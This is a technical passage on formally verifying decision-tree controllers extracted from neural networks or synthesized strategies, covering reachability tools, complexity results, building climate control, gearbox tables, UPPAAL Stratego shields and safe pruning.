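A decision tree and its plant together form a hybrid automaton, which is like a timed automaton except that its variables can follow differential equations. JuliaReach, a general-purpose tool, can analyse such automata directly, but it failed on every system. For cart-pole, it completed four periods in 22 seconds and got stuck in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set. JuliaReach has to consider every possible change of action and work out when each can occur, whereas the specialized algorithm checks the thresholds only at decision times and follows only the branches that the current set can reach.

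### Why a smooth network can be easier

Many neural controllers output a number, such as a steering angle, that changes gradually with the state. Nearby states then get similar actions and tend to stay close together, so one enclosure can contain all their trajectories. The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach. In each control period, it bounds the network's output, holds the action constant and encloses the motion with Taylor models.

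A decision tree can give two almost identical states opposite actions. In cart-pole, an angle of −0.014 leads to a push to the left and an angle of −0.013 to a push to the right. One control period later, the velocities of the two carts differ by almost 0.4 m/s, although the starting velocities spanned only 0.1 m/s. A single enclosure for both would be far too large, so the algorithm has to follow them separately.

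This advantage disappears if the network also chooses from a fixed list of actions. The quadrotor network in *Verisig* selects one of eight actions, so the analysis had to follow every possible sequence of them over 30 steps. It proved that the network keeps the drone within 0.32 m of its plan in each direction. The proof required dividing the starting states into 16 sets, which took 11 to 59 minutes each and about 7.5 hours in total. The tree took 84 seconds for the same starting states without dividing them. Part of the difference comes from the tools and computers, and *Verisig* also has to calculate the outputs of 40 neurons at every decision.

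The quadrotor is unusual because the network and the extracted tree each have their own proof. Schilling and colleagues do not report the tree's fidelity, and neither proof depends on it.

### How hard the problem is in general

Verification can be hard even when the motion between decisions is simple. Schilling and colleagues consider the plant ẋ = u, in which the action directly sets how fast each variable changes. With a control period of 1, each decision adds a fixed amount to each variable. Even so, the reach-avoid problem without a time limit is undecidable.

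The proof uses the closed loop to simulate a two-counter machine. This machine has two whole-number counters and a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. With a suitable program, such a machine can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the machine will ever stop.

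The closed loop needs three state variables, one for each counter and one for the current line number. The tree finds the current line by comparing the line number with thresholds and, where necessary, checks whether a counter is zero. Suppose line 3 is "jump to line 7 if the first counter is zero". If the counter is zero, the tree adds 4 to the line number; otherwise it adds 1. The instruction "stop" sets the line number to 0, which is the goal. The closed loop therefore reaches its goal exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that solved every reach-avoid problem could also decide whether any given program stops.

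With a limit on the number of steps, the reach-avoid problem for this simple plant is decidable but PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input size, even if the computing time grows exponentially. The reach-avoid problem is in PSPACE because a program can search for a bad run one step at a time, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such problems.

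To prove this, Schilling and colleagues simulate a computer whose memory is only as long as its input. Each memory cell becomes a state variable, and two more variables hold the computer's internal state and its position in memory. In their example, the input is one symbol, the tree has 36 leaves, and the step limit is 576. Each additional symbol more than quadruples the limit, while the tree grows only moderately.

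Readable rules can still be hard to verify. An engineer can read these trees and tell exactly what they do in any state, but working out where a run eventually leads can be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

Both results concern the worst case, and trees extracted from real controllers can be much easier to verify. In the benchmarks, tree size is a poor predictor of difficulty. The acrobot tree, with 7 nodes, took longer to verify than the quadrotor tree, with 177. According to Schilling and colleagues, difficulty depends mostly on how often a threshold cuts through the set of reachable states. Pruning a tree may therefore do little to speed up verification if the remaining thresholds lie where the plant spends most of its time.

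## Deploying the extracted tree instead of the network

If engineers deploy the extracted tree and discard the network, a proof about the tree applies to the controller in use. The tree's fidelity to the network then has no bearing on safety, because the network no longer makes any decisions. The proof still depends on the model of the plant, and the tree has to perform well enough to replace the network.

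*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) applies this approach to heating and cooling a building. In simulation, its trees saved more energy than the learned controllers they were meant to replace. Only part of the safety check is a proof, and the rest relies on a learned model of the building.

### From a thermal model to a tree

The original controller combines a neural network with a planner. The network predicts a room's temperature 15 minutes ahead from the current temperature, the thermostat settings (setpoints), the number of people present and four weather variables. The planner generates 1,000 random sequences of setpoints for the next 20 steps, or five hours. It uses the network to predict the result of each and picks the one with the best balance of energy use and comfort. It applies only the first setpoint, then plans again at the next step.

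Because the sequences are random, the planner can make different decisions in identical situations. An and colleagues simulated the same day ten times with the same weather and occupancy. At one point in the day, the planner had more than a 10% chance of choosing 15 °C and more than a 10% chance of choosing 22 °C.

To get a consistent rule, they run the planner many times on the same input and record the setpoint it chooses most often. They cannot do this for every input, because a grid with 20 values for each of the five continuous inputs would have 3.2 million points, and running the planner just once at each, for half a second, would take 444 hours. They therefore draw inputs from the building's records and add a little random noise, so that the examples concentrate on weather the city gets. CART then fits a tree to the examples, with no limit on its depth.

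The tree still returns a setpoint in weather unlike anything in the records, but few or no examples support that choice.

### Two proofs and an estimate

The simulations cover January, when the comfort range is 20 to 23.5 °C. An and colleagues set three requirements:

- if the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the current temperature;
- if the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the current temperature;
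- if the room is comfortable, the probability that it stays comfortable must exceed a limit chosen by the building manager.

When a room is uncomfortable, the requirements specify only the direction of the response, because too strong a response could overshoot. For example, a room that is half a degree too warm may already be cooling quickly.

A program formally checks these two requirements. It follows the path from the root to each leaf and collects the thresholds, which give the range of inputs that reach the leaf. If the temperatures in that range lie outside the comfort range, the program compares them with the setpoint. A leaf that covers 17 to 19 °C with a setpoint of 18 °C fails, because it would not heat a room at 18.5 °C. The program then changes that leaf's setpoint to the middle of the comfort range.

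The 1,199-node tree for Pittsburgh needed no corrections, but the 3,291-node tree for Tucson needed them in 88 of its 1,646 leaves. An and colleagues do not say whether the planner or the extraction caused those faults.

This check requires no model of the building, so it proves properties of the rules alone. It shows that the controller calls for heat when a room is cold, but not that the room gets warmer, which also depends on the boiler and the windows.

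The printed algorithm can also miss faulty leaves, because it examines a leaf only if the leaf's whole temperature range lies outside the comfort range. A leaf that covers 19 to 21 °C with a setpoint of 19 °C would not be examined, although it fails to heat a room at 19.5 °C. Examining every leaf whose range overlaps the uncomfortable temperatures would fix this.

For comfortable rooms, the check is probabilistic. The program samples inputs, computes the tree's setpoint for each, and uses the neural network to predict the next temperature. The room stayed comfortable in 94.6% of the samples for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. If the limit were 95%, only the Tucson tree would pass. An and colleagues do not report the number of samples, so these estimates have no stated margin of error.

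### What the estimate assumes about the building

The estimate relies on the same network that the planner used to choose the setpoints. If the network underestimates how much heat a room loses on windy nights, the planner chooses setpoints that are too low, the tree copies them, and the check predicts that the room stays warm. An error in this thermal model can therefore cause a fault and also keep the check from detecting it. To turn the estimate into a proof, an engineer would need a guaranteed limit on the network's prediction error and would have to widen every predicted temperature by that amount.

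The estimate also covers only one step. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number of steps. If a room leaves the comfort range only after several steps, the one-step test wrongly passes the starting state but fails the last state before the exit. They conclude that the number of failures stays the same.

That conclusion is wrong. Suppose a room cools from 20.7 °C to 20.5, 20.3, 20.1 and then 19.9 °C. From each of the four comfortable temperatures, the room leaves the range within four steps, but the one-step test counts only 20.1 °C as a failure. The test therefore gives a failure rate of 25%, while the true rate over four steps is 100%.

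The published percentages therefore describe only the next 15 minutes. If every step had an independent 94.6% chance of success, the room would have an 80% chance of staying comfortable for an hour and a 33% chance of staying comfortable for five hours. Real failures probably cluster in certain weather, so the true figures could be much better, but the one-step test cannot measure them.

### Energy, comfort and computing time

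An and colleagues tested the trees in EnergyPlus, a detailed building simulator, on a five-zone building of 463 m². EnergyPlus calculates temperatures without the learned network, so these tests could reveal errors that the probabilistic check misses. The table gives the energy saved in a month compared with the building's standard rule-based controller. CLUE is an earlier learned controller that accounts for uncertainty in its thermal model.

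| City | CLUE | Extracted tree | Additional savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 129.6 kWh | 149.6 kWh | 15% |
| Tucson | 32.5 kWh | 71.8 kWh | 121% |

The paper's headline figure, that the trees save 68.4% more energy than CLUE, is roughly the average of the two cities' percentages. Most of it comes from Tucson, where CLUE saved little. Across both cities, the trees saved 221.4 kWh, 37% more than CLUE's 162.1 kWh. These percentages compare savings, so total energy use fell by much less. Comfort improved by 14.8% on average.

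An and colleagues attribute the trees' efficiency to using the planner's most frequent choice, which removes the planner's random variation. Extraction can therefore improve a controller as well as simplify it.

The tree chooses a setpoint in 0.19 milliseconds. This is 1,127 times as fast as an older planner, which takes 213 milliseconds, and 1,728 times as fast as CLUE, which takes 326. Even CLUE is fast enough, because decisions are 15 minutes apart. The tree's practical benefit is that it can run on cheap hardware in the building, although An and colleagues timed the controllers on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card.

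### A driving tree trained with safety distances

*Can you trust your autonomous car?* (2021) applies the same idea to driving. Its method trains a network to keep safety distances, then extracts a decision tree with a procedure designed to preserve safe behaviour. The tree was safer than the network and easier to read, so on both counts it was the better controller to deploy.

The paper also proves that the extracted controller avoids all catastrophic events, but only for linearised dynamics, in which linear equations approximate the car's motion. A common approximation replaces the sine of the car's heading angle with the angle itself. The difference is negligible at 5 degrees, but at 30 degrees a car that travels 20 m moves 10 m sideways, while the linear model gives almost 10.5 m. A safety margin of more than half a metre would absorb this error, but an engineer would still have to show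 that the accumulated error never exceeds the margin.

### A gear table with 30 entries

Car manufacturers have a regulatory reason to discard the network. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related vehicle software, does not cover machine learning, and engineers normally use look-up tables. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) therefore turned a network that selects gears into a decision tree, and then into a look-up table.

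The network reads the vehicle speed, the engine speed and the position of the accelerator pedal. Laflamme and colleagues sampled its decisions at 100 values of each input, or a million combinations, and fitted trees of fixed depth. They then cut the range of each input at every threshold the tree uses for it. If the tree has Nᵢ thresholds for input i, the table has

S = (N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × (N₃ + 1)

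entries. One tree of depth 3 has two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries.

Laflamme and colleagues compared this tree with the network it was extracted from and with an existing gear-shifting program in a simulated driving test. The test allows ten faults. A fault occurs when the car strays too far from the prescribed speed for more than a second.

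| Controller | Miles per gallon | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Tree of depth 3 | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing program | 38.76 | 8 |

The tree beats the existing program on both measures but keeps only 27% of the network's gain in fuel economy. It is also a favourable example, because Laflamme and colleagues selected it as a small tree that outperformed the existing program.

Reading the table revealed a fault. With light pressure on the pedal and a speed above 39.54 km/h, the table selects eighth gear at engine speeds up to 3,667 rpm but fifth gear at higher engine speeds. In the simulated test, the tree shifted down to fifth while the network stayed in eighth. An engineer can correct the entry by hand and test the table again.

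Some faults are much harder to see in a table because they depend on the closed loop. At speeds up to 20.45 km/h with light pedal pressure, the table selects second gear if the engine speed is at most 2,091 rpm, and third gear otherwise. Suppose the engine turns at 2,400 rpm in second gear and 1,700 rpm in third at the same road speed. The table then selects third gear whenever the transmission is in second, and second whenever it is in third, so the transmission keeps switching.

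Whether this happens in the real car depends on its gear ratios. The risk may be greater in service, because the table updates every 2 milliseconds, while the network decided every 0.5 seconds in training. Laflamme and colleagues found that their learned controllers changed gear much more often than the existing program. They attribute this to the training reward, which ignored comfort and wear.

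The table was tested in simulation but not with a model checker. Model checking a timed automaton with a clock measuring the time since the last gear change could show whether two changes ever occur within, say, one second. A proof that they never do would apply to the deployed table, provided the model of the transmission is right.

### The price in performance and size

A larger tree can copy a network more closely. Laflamme and colleagues fitted trees to 34 networks and found that trees with a depth of about 9 or more reliably matched the networks' fuel economy. Shallower trees sometimes did as well, but their results varied more, and trees of depth 3 also did worse on driving tests that the networks had not trained on.

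A table grows much faster than the tree it comes from. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 thresholds. If they are spread evenly over three inputs, the table has 22³, or 10,648, entries. A tree of depth 9 has up to 511 thresholds, which, spread the same way, produce about 5 million entries. Engineers could install such a tree directly, but they would lose the short table that made inspection possible.

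Even a very large tree may not quite match its network. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 9,757-node tree for a running robot, and it scored about 4% less than the network.

Some trees are larger than their task requires. In the building study, performance stopped improving after about 100 examples, but the trees kept growing as An and colleagues added more. Those 100 examples took 28 minutes to generate. A tree fitted to them has at most 100 leaves, far fewer than the 1,646 in the Tucson tree. The extra leaves may reproduce distinctions that hardly affect comfort or energy use.

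Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, describe a tool that removes such distinctions and guarantees a limit on the loss. It works on Markov decision processes, which are models with finitely many states in which each action leads to the next states with known probabilities. If V is the best achievable value from the initial state and V̂ is the value with the tree, the tool guarantees

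|V̂ − V| ≤ ε.

The tool leaves out decisions for states that the controller never reaches, and then decisions that barely affect the value, which could be the probability of reaching a goal safely. The probabilistic model checker Storm calculates the tree's value before the tool returns the tree, so the guarantee does not depend on each simplification being harmless.

In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sending it south instead. A tree that reproduces the best controller exactly has 33 nodes. The tool finds an equally good tree with 21 nodes, and one with five nodes if ε is 0.001. With the smallest tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right along it to the side, and then down.

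This route carries a slightly higher risk of sliding into an obstacle. An ε of 0.001 allows up to one additional failure in 1,000 runs, which may be acceptable for a repair robot but not for a machine that works near people. The method also requires a finite model with known probabilities, so engineers cannot apply it directly to continuous motion or to a building whose behaviour is modelled only by a neural network.

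Safety and performance do not always conflict. In experiments by König and colleagues, retraining on counterexamples lowered the cart-pole score. But when the task was driving a car out of a valley, retraining raised the average score from 84 to 92 and made most of the trees provably successful.

### Searching for a tree without a network

Engineers who intend to discard the network may not need to train one. König and colleagues, for instance, started from trees trained directly by reinforcement learning. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2025) goes further with a program that searches through all trees up to a chosen size. The program needs a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action, but no equations for the plant.

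The engineer specifies the permitted thresholds, the starting states and the goal, such as reaching a hilltop in as few steps as possible. The program runs each candidate tree in the simulator and keeps the best. When the search ends, no other permitted tree performs better from those starting states, and no smaller one performs equally well. If the search finds no tree that reaches the goal, then no permitted tree can. Imitating a network offers neither guarantee, because a poor tree may result from flaws in the network, the examples or the fitting algorithm.

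The difficulty is the number of candidates. For a fixed tree shape with n comparisons, P possible comparisons and A actions, there are up to

Pⁿ × Aⁿ⁺¹

trees. The program skips many of them by examining earlier runs. Suppose a tree tests whether x ≥ 1, and the smallest value of x that passes this test during the run is 2.3. Replacing the threshold with 2 would not change any decision, so the program goes straight to 3.

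For cart-pole with 100 starting states and trees of depth 2, this reduced the number of trees to test from 2.2 million to 88,000 and the computing time from 7.5 to 1.3 seconds. On a pendulum task, computing time fell from 131 to 24 seconds.

The search time still grows exponentially with the number of comparisons allowed. For cart-pole with trees of depth 3, raising the limit from three comparisons to six increased the average time from 0.1 to 40 seconds. For the building controller, which has six inputs, a single tree shape with ten comparisons, 20 thresholds per input and two actions would allow about 10²⁴ trees. The Pittsburgh tree has roughly 600 comparisons. For a task of that size, imitating a learned controller remains the practical option.

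The guarantee also depends on which thresholds the rules can use. If the braking rule could use only multiples of 20 m, the search could not return the 30 m rule. The plant must be deterministic, and the controller must choose from a small set of actions, which excludes random weather and continuously variable steering unless engineers simplify the task.

The method by Demirović and colleagues guarantees the best result only for the starting states it tests. A tree that works from 100 starting positions may still fail from a position between two of them. To cover the whole range, an engineer would have to verify the finished tree with a method such as the continuous-time algorithm by Schilling and colleagues. That verification requires the equations of motion, which the search does not need.

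## Turning UPPAAL Stratego strategies into decision trees

In the earlier sections, engineers started with a finished controller and had to repair the rules or retrain if a check failed. UPPAAL Stratego instead computes which actions are safe in each state of a model before learning which of them works best. A separate tool then compresses the resulting strategy into a decision tree. The tree keeps the safety guarantee without a new proof if the compression changes no decisions or only removes allowed actions.

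*SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined these steps. The title stands for "safe, optimal and small", and the main example is an adaptive cruise control in which a car called Ego follows a car called Front. Once a second, each car chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s² ("brake", "hold" or "accelerate"). Their speeds range from 20 m/s forwards to 10 m/s in reverse. The gap must stay above 5 m, and within that limit Ego should follow as closely as possible.

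### A game against the environment

A timed game is a timed automaton whose edges belong to two players. The controller chooses Ego's acceleration, and the environment chooses Front's. *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees with Linear Classifiers* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2019) defines a winning strategy as one that achieves its objective whatever the opponent does. Solving a game produces a controller, whereas ordinary model checking tests a given one.

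For a safety property, the solution takes four steps:

1. Start with the set of all states in which the gap exceeds 5 m.
2. Remove every state in which each of Ego's actions could lead out of the set, for some choice by Front.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, permit exactly those actions that keep the cars in the set whatever Front does.

The result is the most permissive safe strategy. If W is the final set of states, the strategy σ permits

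σ(s) = {a : every state that can follow s under action a lies in W}.

Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s. In the worst case, Front immediately brakes until it is reversing at 10 m/s, and Ego has to do the same. If Ego brakes at once, the gap stays the same. If it first holds its speed for a second, the gap shrinks by 20 m, and if it first accelerates for a second, the gap shrinks by 42 m. The strategy therefore permits braking when the gap is above 5 m, holding above 25 m and accelerating above 47 m.

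An action can be unsafe long before a crash. If Ego holds its speed at a gap of 20 m while Front brakes, the gap is still 19 m a second later, but Ego is now 2 m/s faster than Front. If Front keeps braking, the gap falls to zero even if Ego brakes as hard as it can.

### Learning among the safe actions

The timed game contains no probabilities, because the strategy must be safe against every move that Front can make, however unlikely. UPPAAL Stratego then adds probabilities and simulates many runs in which Ego takes only permitted actions. From these runs it learns which permitted action has the lowest expected cost, here the gap summed over the run. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, Ego may follow less closely, but it stays safe as long as Front makes only moves that the game allows.

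Researchers call a permissive safe strategy a shield when it restricts another controller. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, tested a shield on a program that has to keep a ball bouncing. Because each hit was penalised, the program learned never to hit the ball when it had no shield, and the ball came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield, it learned to hit the ball about 35 times in two minutes, and the ball never came to rest in another 10,000 runs.

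The controller behind a shield can also be a person. *Algebraically explainable controllers* (Jüngermann, Křetínský and Weininger, 2023) describes the permissive cruise strategy as an emergency braking system that lets the driver make any safe choice.

### From a table to an exact tree

UPPAAL Stratego stores a strategy as a list with one entry for each combination of values. For cruise control, the list has 5,931,154 entries, but the controller has a decision to make in only 304,752 of them. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, report that the file for the safe cruise strategy takes up 418 MB. The chips that run such controllers may have a few kilobytes of memory.

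Four states with both cars at 10 m/s show how a tree replaces the list. The last column gives a choice the learning step might make.

| Gap | Safe actions | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | brake | brake |
| 40 m | brake, hold | hold |
| 60 m | brake, hold, accelerate | accelerate |
| 80 m | brake, hold, accelerate | accelerate |

The tree-building algorithm looks for the threshold that best separates states with different entries. It measures how mixed a group of states is by its entropy,

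H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of states with the i-th entry. For the column of safe actions, the shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so H is 1.5. A threshold of 50 m reduces the average entropy of the two groups to 0.5, while 30 m leaves 0.69 and 70 m leaves 1.19. The algorithm therefore splits at 50 m first. It then splits the lower group at 30 m, which brings the entropy of every leaf to zero. The finished tree has five nodes, two of them comparisons and three of them leaves.

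Machine-learning programs usually stop before this point, because a tree that memorizes its training data tends to do badly on new data. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) explain in *dtControl* that memorizing is the aim here, because the list already contains every state for which the strategy is defined, and a single wrong leaf could cause a crash. Unlike the trees that imitated the Pong networks, an exact tree agrees with the list in every listed state, so the safety proof for the list also covers the tree.

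The *SOS* paper compares exact trees with binary decision diagrams, which usually test one bit of a number at a time. Its other two models are a two-room heating system and a pair of water tanks.

| Model | Entries in the list | Smallest diagram (nodes) | Exact tree (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5,931,154 | 3,470 | 2,713 |
| Two rooms | 1,924,708 | 16,370 | 487 |
| Two tanks | 23,182 | 65 | 1 |

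The tree for the two tanks is a single leaf, so one action is right in all 23,182 states. This would be hard to notice in the list. The tools can also export a tree as nested if-statements in C, which run directly on a small chip.

### Why only permissive strategies can be pruned safely

A tree with 2,713 nodes fits on a chip but is too large for a person to understand. Pruning shrinks it by merging leaves. Whether this is safe depends on which column of the four-state table the tree represents.

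Among the learned choices, the leaf for 20 m contains "brake" and the leaf for 40 m contains "hold". A merged leaf has to give one action for both states, and if that action is "hold", Ego can crash from 20 m. The usual machine-learning rule of taking the most common action is no safer, because over all four states it selects "accelerate", which closes a 20 m gap even faster. Braking would be safe in all four states, but the list of learned choices no longer contains that information.

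The list of safe actions does contain it. The leaf for 20 m permits {brake} and the leaf for 40 m permits {brake, hold}. Safe pruning, the method in *SOS*, replaces them with a leaf that permits only the actions they share:

{brake} ∩ {brake, hold} = {brake}.

The smaller tree still permits only safe actions. A permissive strategy is safe if every run that follows it is safe. Removing permitted actions adds no new runs, so the strategy stays safe as long as every state keeps at least one action. The method therefore does not merge two leaves that have no action in common.

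The loss is in performance, because Ego now has to brake at 40 m, where holding its speed would have been safe.

Ashok and colleagues therefore prune before the learning step. They fit a tree to the permissive strategy, prune it, have UPPAAL Stratego learn again using only the remaining actions, and represent the new choices with an exact tree. They can also stop splitting a group once it contains fewer than k states, and then permit only actions that are safe in every state of the group. The table shows their results for cruise control, where the cost is the accumulated gap and lower is better.

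| Pruning rounds | k | Nodes in the final tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (no early stop) | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,929 | 3,030 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| 2 | 2 | 1,267 | 4,240 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,131 | 14,039 |

All five trees are safe. Two rounds of pruning halve the tree's size but raise the cost by 61%. Adding early stopping removes another 136 nodes but more than triples the cost, so an engineer has to measure performance again after every change.

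Pruning does not always reduce performance. In the two-room model, stopping at groups of 50 states reduced the tree from 543 to 497 nodes and the cost from 2,096 to 1,989. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the learning step works faster when it has fewer actions to try.

The argument about removing runs does not extend to liveness. Kinská and colleagues give an example with two states, s and t. In s, going left reaches the goal and going right leads to t. In t, going right reaches the goal and going left leads back to s. All four actions are compatible with reaching the goal, so a carelessly built permissive strategy would allow them all. If pruning then keeps only "right" in s and "left" in t, the controller moves between the two states forever. To prevent this, the permissive strategy must contain only actions that make progress towards the goal.

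### A safe controller that is useless

In the four-state example, another round of pruning merges {brake} with {brake, hold, accelerate} and leaves a single leaf, "brake". The same thing happens in the full cruise model. The 2020 version of dtControl reduces a permissive strategy to one action per state while it builds the tree, giving priority to the action that is permitted most often. That action is braking, which is safe almost everywhere. The exact tree for the permissive strategy has 987 nodes, and the reduced one has three.

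The three-node tree makes Ego brake until it reaches its minimum speed, which in this model means reversing at 10 m/s. The tree satisfies the safety property and would pass `A[] gap > 5`, but it is useless for driving. This behaviour is obvious in three nodes but would be hard to spot in a table with 295,615 states. Jüngermann and colleagues give a similar example, an emergency braking system that prevents every crash by stopping the car immediately.

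Small trees can also reveal mistakes in the model. According to *dtControl*, the compact cruise controller braked when the car in front was far away, which exposed a bug. Jüngermann and colleagues trace a flaw of this kind to the sensor, which has a range of 200 m. Once Front is out of range, the model allows a different car to appear at 200 m at any speed, including 10 m/s in reverse. If Ego is driving at 20 m/s, the gap shrinks by 225 m before Ego matches that speed, so the cars collide. A safe strategy therefore has to slow Ego down as the gap approaches 200 m, although both cars can drive at full speed when the gap is 150 m. The strategy was correct for the model, so checking the safety property again would not have revealed the flaw.

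Jüngermann and colleagues extended the sensor's range to 250 m and limited reversing to 6 m/s. They then looked for a small tree that keeps every safe action of the corrected strategy, which has 320,523 states:

| Comparisons in the tree | Nodes |
|---|---|
| one variable with a constant | 869 |
| weighted sums of variables as well | 369 |
| quadratic formulas as well | 11 |

Experts had earlier designed an 11-node tree by hand from the equations of motion. Jüngermann and colleagues found one of the same size automatically, using support vector machines, which compute a boundary between two groups of points. For Ego's speed v, Front's speed w and a gap d, the tree permits accelerating if

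d − v²/4 + w²/4 − 5v + 3w > 19.5,

apart from special cases at the speed limits. The paper prints the constant with the opposite sign, which must be a misprint. With both cars at 10 m/s, the formula permits accelerating from a gap of 40 m. The equations of motion give the same answer, because accelerating for a second before braking would cost 34 m in this version of the model, and more than 5 m must remain.

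A tree with few nodes can still be hard to read. For a ten-room heating system, the same method reached the smallest possible size, 49 nodes, but some of its formulas have up to 35 terms. A simpler tree for that system, which keeps only one action per state, has seven nodes and uses the temperatures of two rooms, so *dtControl* points out that eight of the ten sensors are unnecessary. Some strategies still need large trees. The best tree in *dtControl 2.0* for a truck with a trailer has 31,499 nodes.

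### What the guarantee rests on

The proof applies to the strategy within the timed game, and it also holds for a decision tree that represents the strategy exactly or has been safely pruned. Whether it holds for the real cars depends on how well the game represents them.

The game discretises distances and speeds to whole numbers, while the real values vary continuously. The cruise model in *SOS* therefore stores a lower and an upper bound for each continuous variable. A version of Euler's method, which advances the motion in small steps, computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true values throughout the control period. The tool then rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the strategy is also safe between decisions and for values between whole numbers.

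This protection makes the controller more cautious, increasing the accumulated gap by 42%, from 1,855 to 2,627. The list also grew from 1.8 million to 5.9 million entries, but the exact tree stayed about the same size.

The model of the environment matters even more. In the game, Front never brakes harder than 2 m/s², but a real car can brake at 8 m/s². Suppose both cars drive at 10 m/s with a gap of 26 m, where the strategy permits holding speed. If Front brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 6.25 m, which is 32.25 m ahead of Ego's starting point. Ego travels 10 m before its next decision and needs another 25 m to stop at 2 m/s², so it hits Front. The tree's rules are correct for the game, but the game doesn't let Front brake this hard.

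As with the grid tables, the proof does not extend to states outside the list, although the tree still returns an action there.

### Newer shields and more compact strategies

UPPAAL Coshy produced the shield for the bouncing ball. It handles models with nonlinear motion and random events, for which games cannot in general be solved exactly. It divides the state space into cells, simulates a few evenly spaced states from each cell under every action, and records which cells they reach. It then solves the game on the cells in the four steps described above.

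The simulations may miss a cell that the system can reach, so the shield may permit an unsafe action. Because the simulations under-approximate the reachable cells, they do not prove the shield safe, and Brorholt and colleagues therefore test their shields with statistical model checking. They saw no unsafe runs in 10,000 for any of their four models. For the ball under its shield, the probability of failure is therefore below 0.053% with 99% confidence. The paper's summary gives "at least 99.47% safe" for all four shields, which appears to be a slip for 99.947%.

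A second program, CAAP, merges neighbouring cells that permit the same actions into larger boxes, which form the leaves of a decision tree. The tree permits exactly the same actions as the grid.

| Model | Cells | Boxes after merging | Time for the shield | Time for merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
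| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

A better choice of variables can reduce the size of a shield more than merging does. If the grid for the ball uses its mechanical energy instead of its height, 1,300 cells are enough, the shield takes 5 seconds to compute, and merging leaves 79 boxes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that converting such shields to trees makes them smaller by a further one to two orders of magnitude. Larger cells alone would not work for the ball, because they make the shield stricter, and a very coarse grid may leave no action that counts as safe.

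Decision trees can contain the same subtree several times. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) merges these copies while keeping readable comparisons like "temperature ≤ 19", which would take at least five decisions in a bit-level diagram. The benchmarks include permissive strategies from UPPAAL. Predicate decision diagrams were no larger than the trees in half of the cases, and on average they closed 88% of the size gap between bit-level diagrams and trees. They are therefore more an alternative to trees than an improvement on them.

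Compression also depends on which strategy the solver returns. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) instead searches for the best strategy that a tree of a given depth can represent. In one of its examples, a tree of depth 2 can represent an optimal strategy, while the strategy computed by the model checker Storm does not fit into a tree of depth 5.

The tool by Kinská and colleagues, which uses Storm to keep a tree's loss of value within a set limit, also prunes step by step. It tries removing each comparison whose branches are both leaves, makes the cut that loses the least value, and repeats this until any further cut would exceed the limit. This takes many runs of the model checker, but it also works for goals other than safety, where removing options can do harm. With a permitted loss of 0.01, a single leaf was enough for nearly half of the 38 benchmarks. In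 those models, taking one preferred action, or a random one wherever that action is unavailable, is almost as good as the best strategy.

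## Verifying learned plans for groups of vehicles

For groups of vehicles, the exhaustive search that UPPAAL Stratego performs before learning soon runs out of memory. In *Verifiable and Scalable Mission-Plan Synthesis for Autonomous Agents*, Gu, Enoiu and colleagues therefore use a method called MCRL, which first learns a complete plan from random simulations and then checks it in UPPAAL. The plan is a table that the vehicles use directly. It isn't extracted from a neural network, so there is no need to measure its fidelity to one. A successful check proves that the checked properties hold for the table combined with a model of the vehicles and their surroundings.

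Volvo Construction Equipment supplied the example, an autonomous quarry. Wheel loaders dig stones and load them into trucks. Each truck takes its load to a primary crusher and then carries the crushed stone to a secondary crusher. Vehicles with a low battery have to recharge. The plan decides where each vehicle goes next and when it starts a task.

### Vehicles and tasks as timed automata

A path-finding algorithm first computes the shortest routes between the stone pile, the crushers and the charging point, and the UPPAAL model keeps only their travel times. Each vehicle has two automata. The movement automaton has a location for each stop and each journey between stops, and the task automaton has a location for each task and one for being idle.

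If loading takes between 3 and 5 minutes, the loading location has the invariant `x <= 5` and the edge out of it has the guard `x >= 3`. A guard on the edge into the location requires the truck to be at the stone pile, to have finished its previous task and to have enough charge. Journey times also vary, because a truck may have to wait for another to leave a crusher.

TAMAA, the group's earlier tool, uses UPPAAL to search for a single run that moves all the stones in time, with the query `E<> (stone == 0 && x <= LIMIT)`. This run is the plan, but it contains only one duration for each task and gives no instructions for other durations. Gu, Jensen and colleagues solve this problem in *Verifiable Strategy Synthesis for Multiple Autonomous Agents* with a timed game in which the environment decides when each journey and task ends. A winning strategy covers all durations, but finding one still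 requires an exhaustive search.

### Filling in the table

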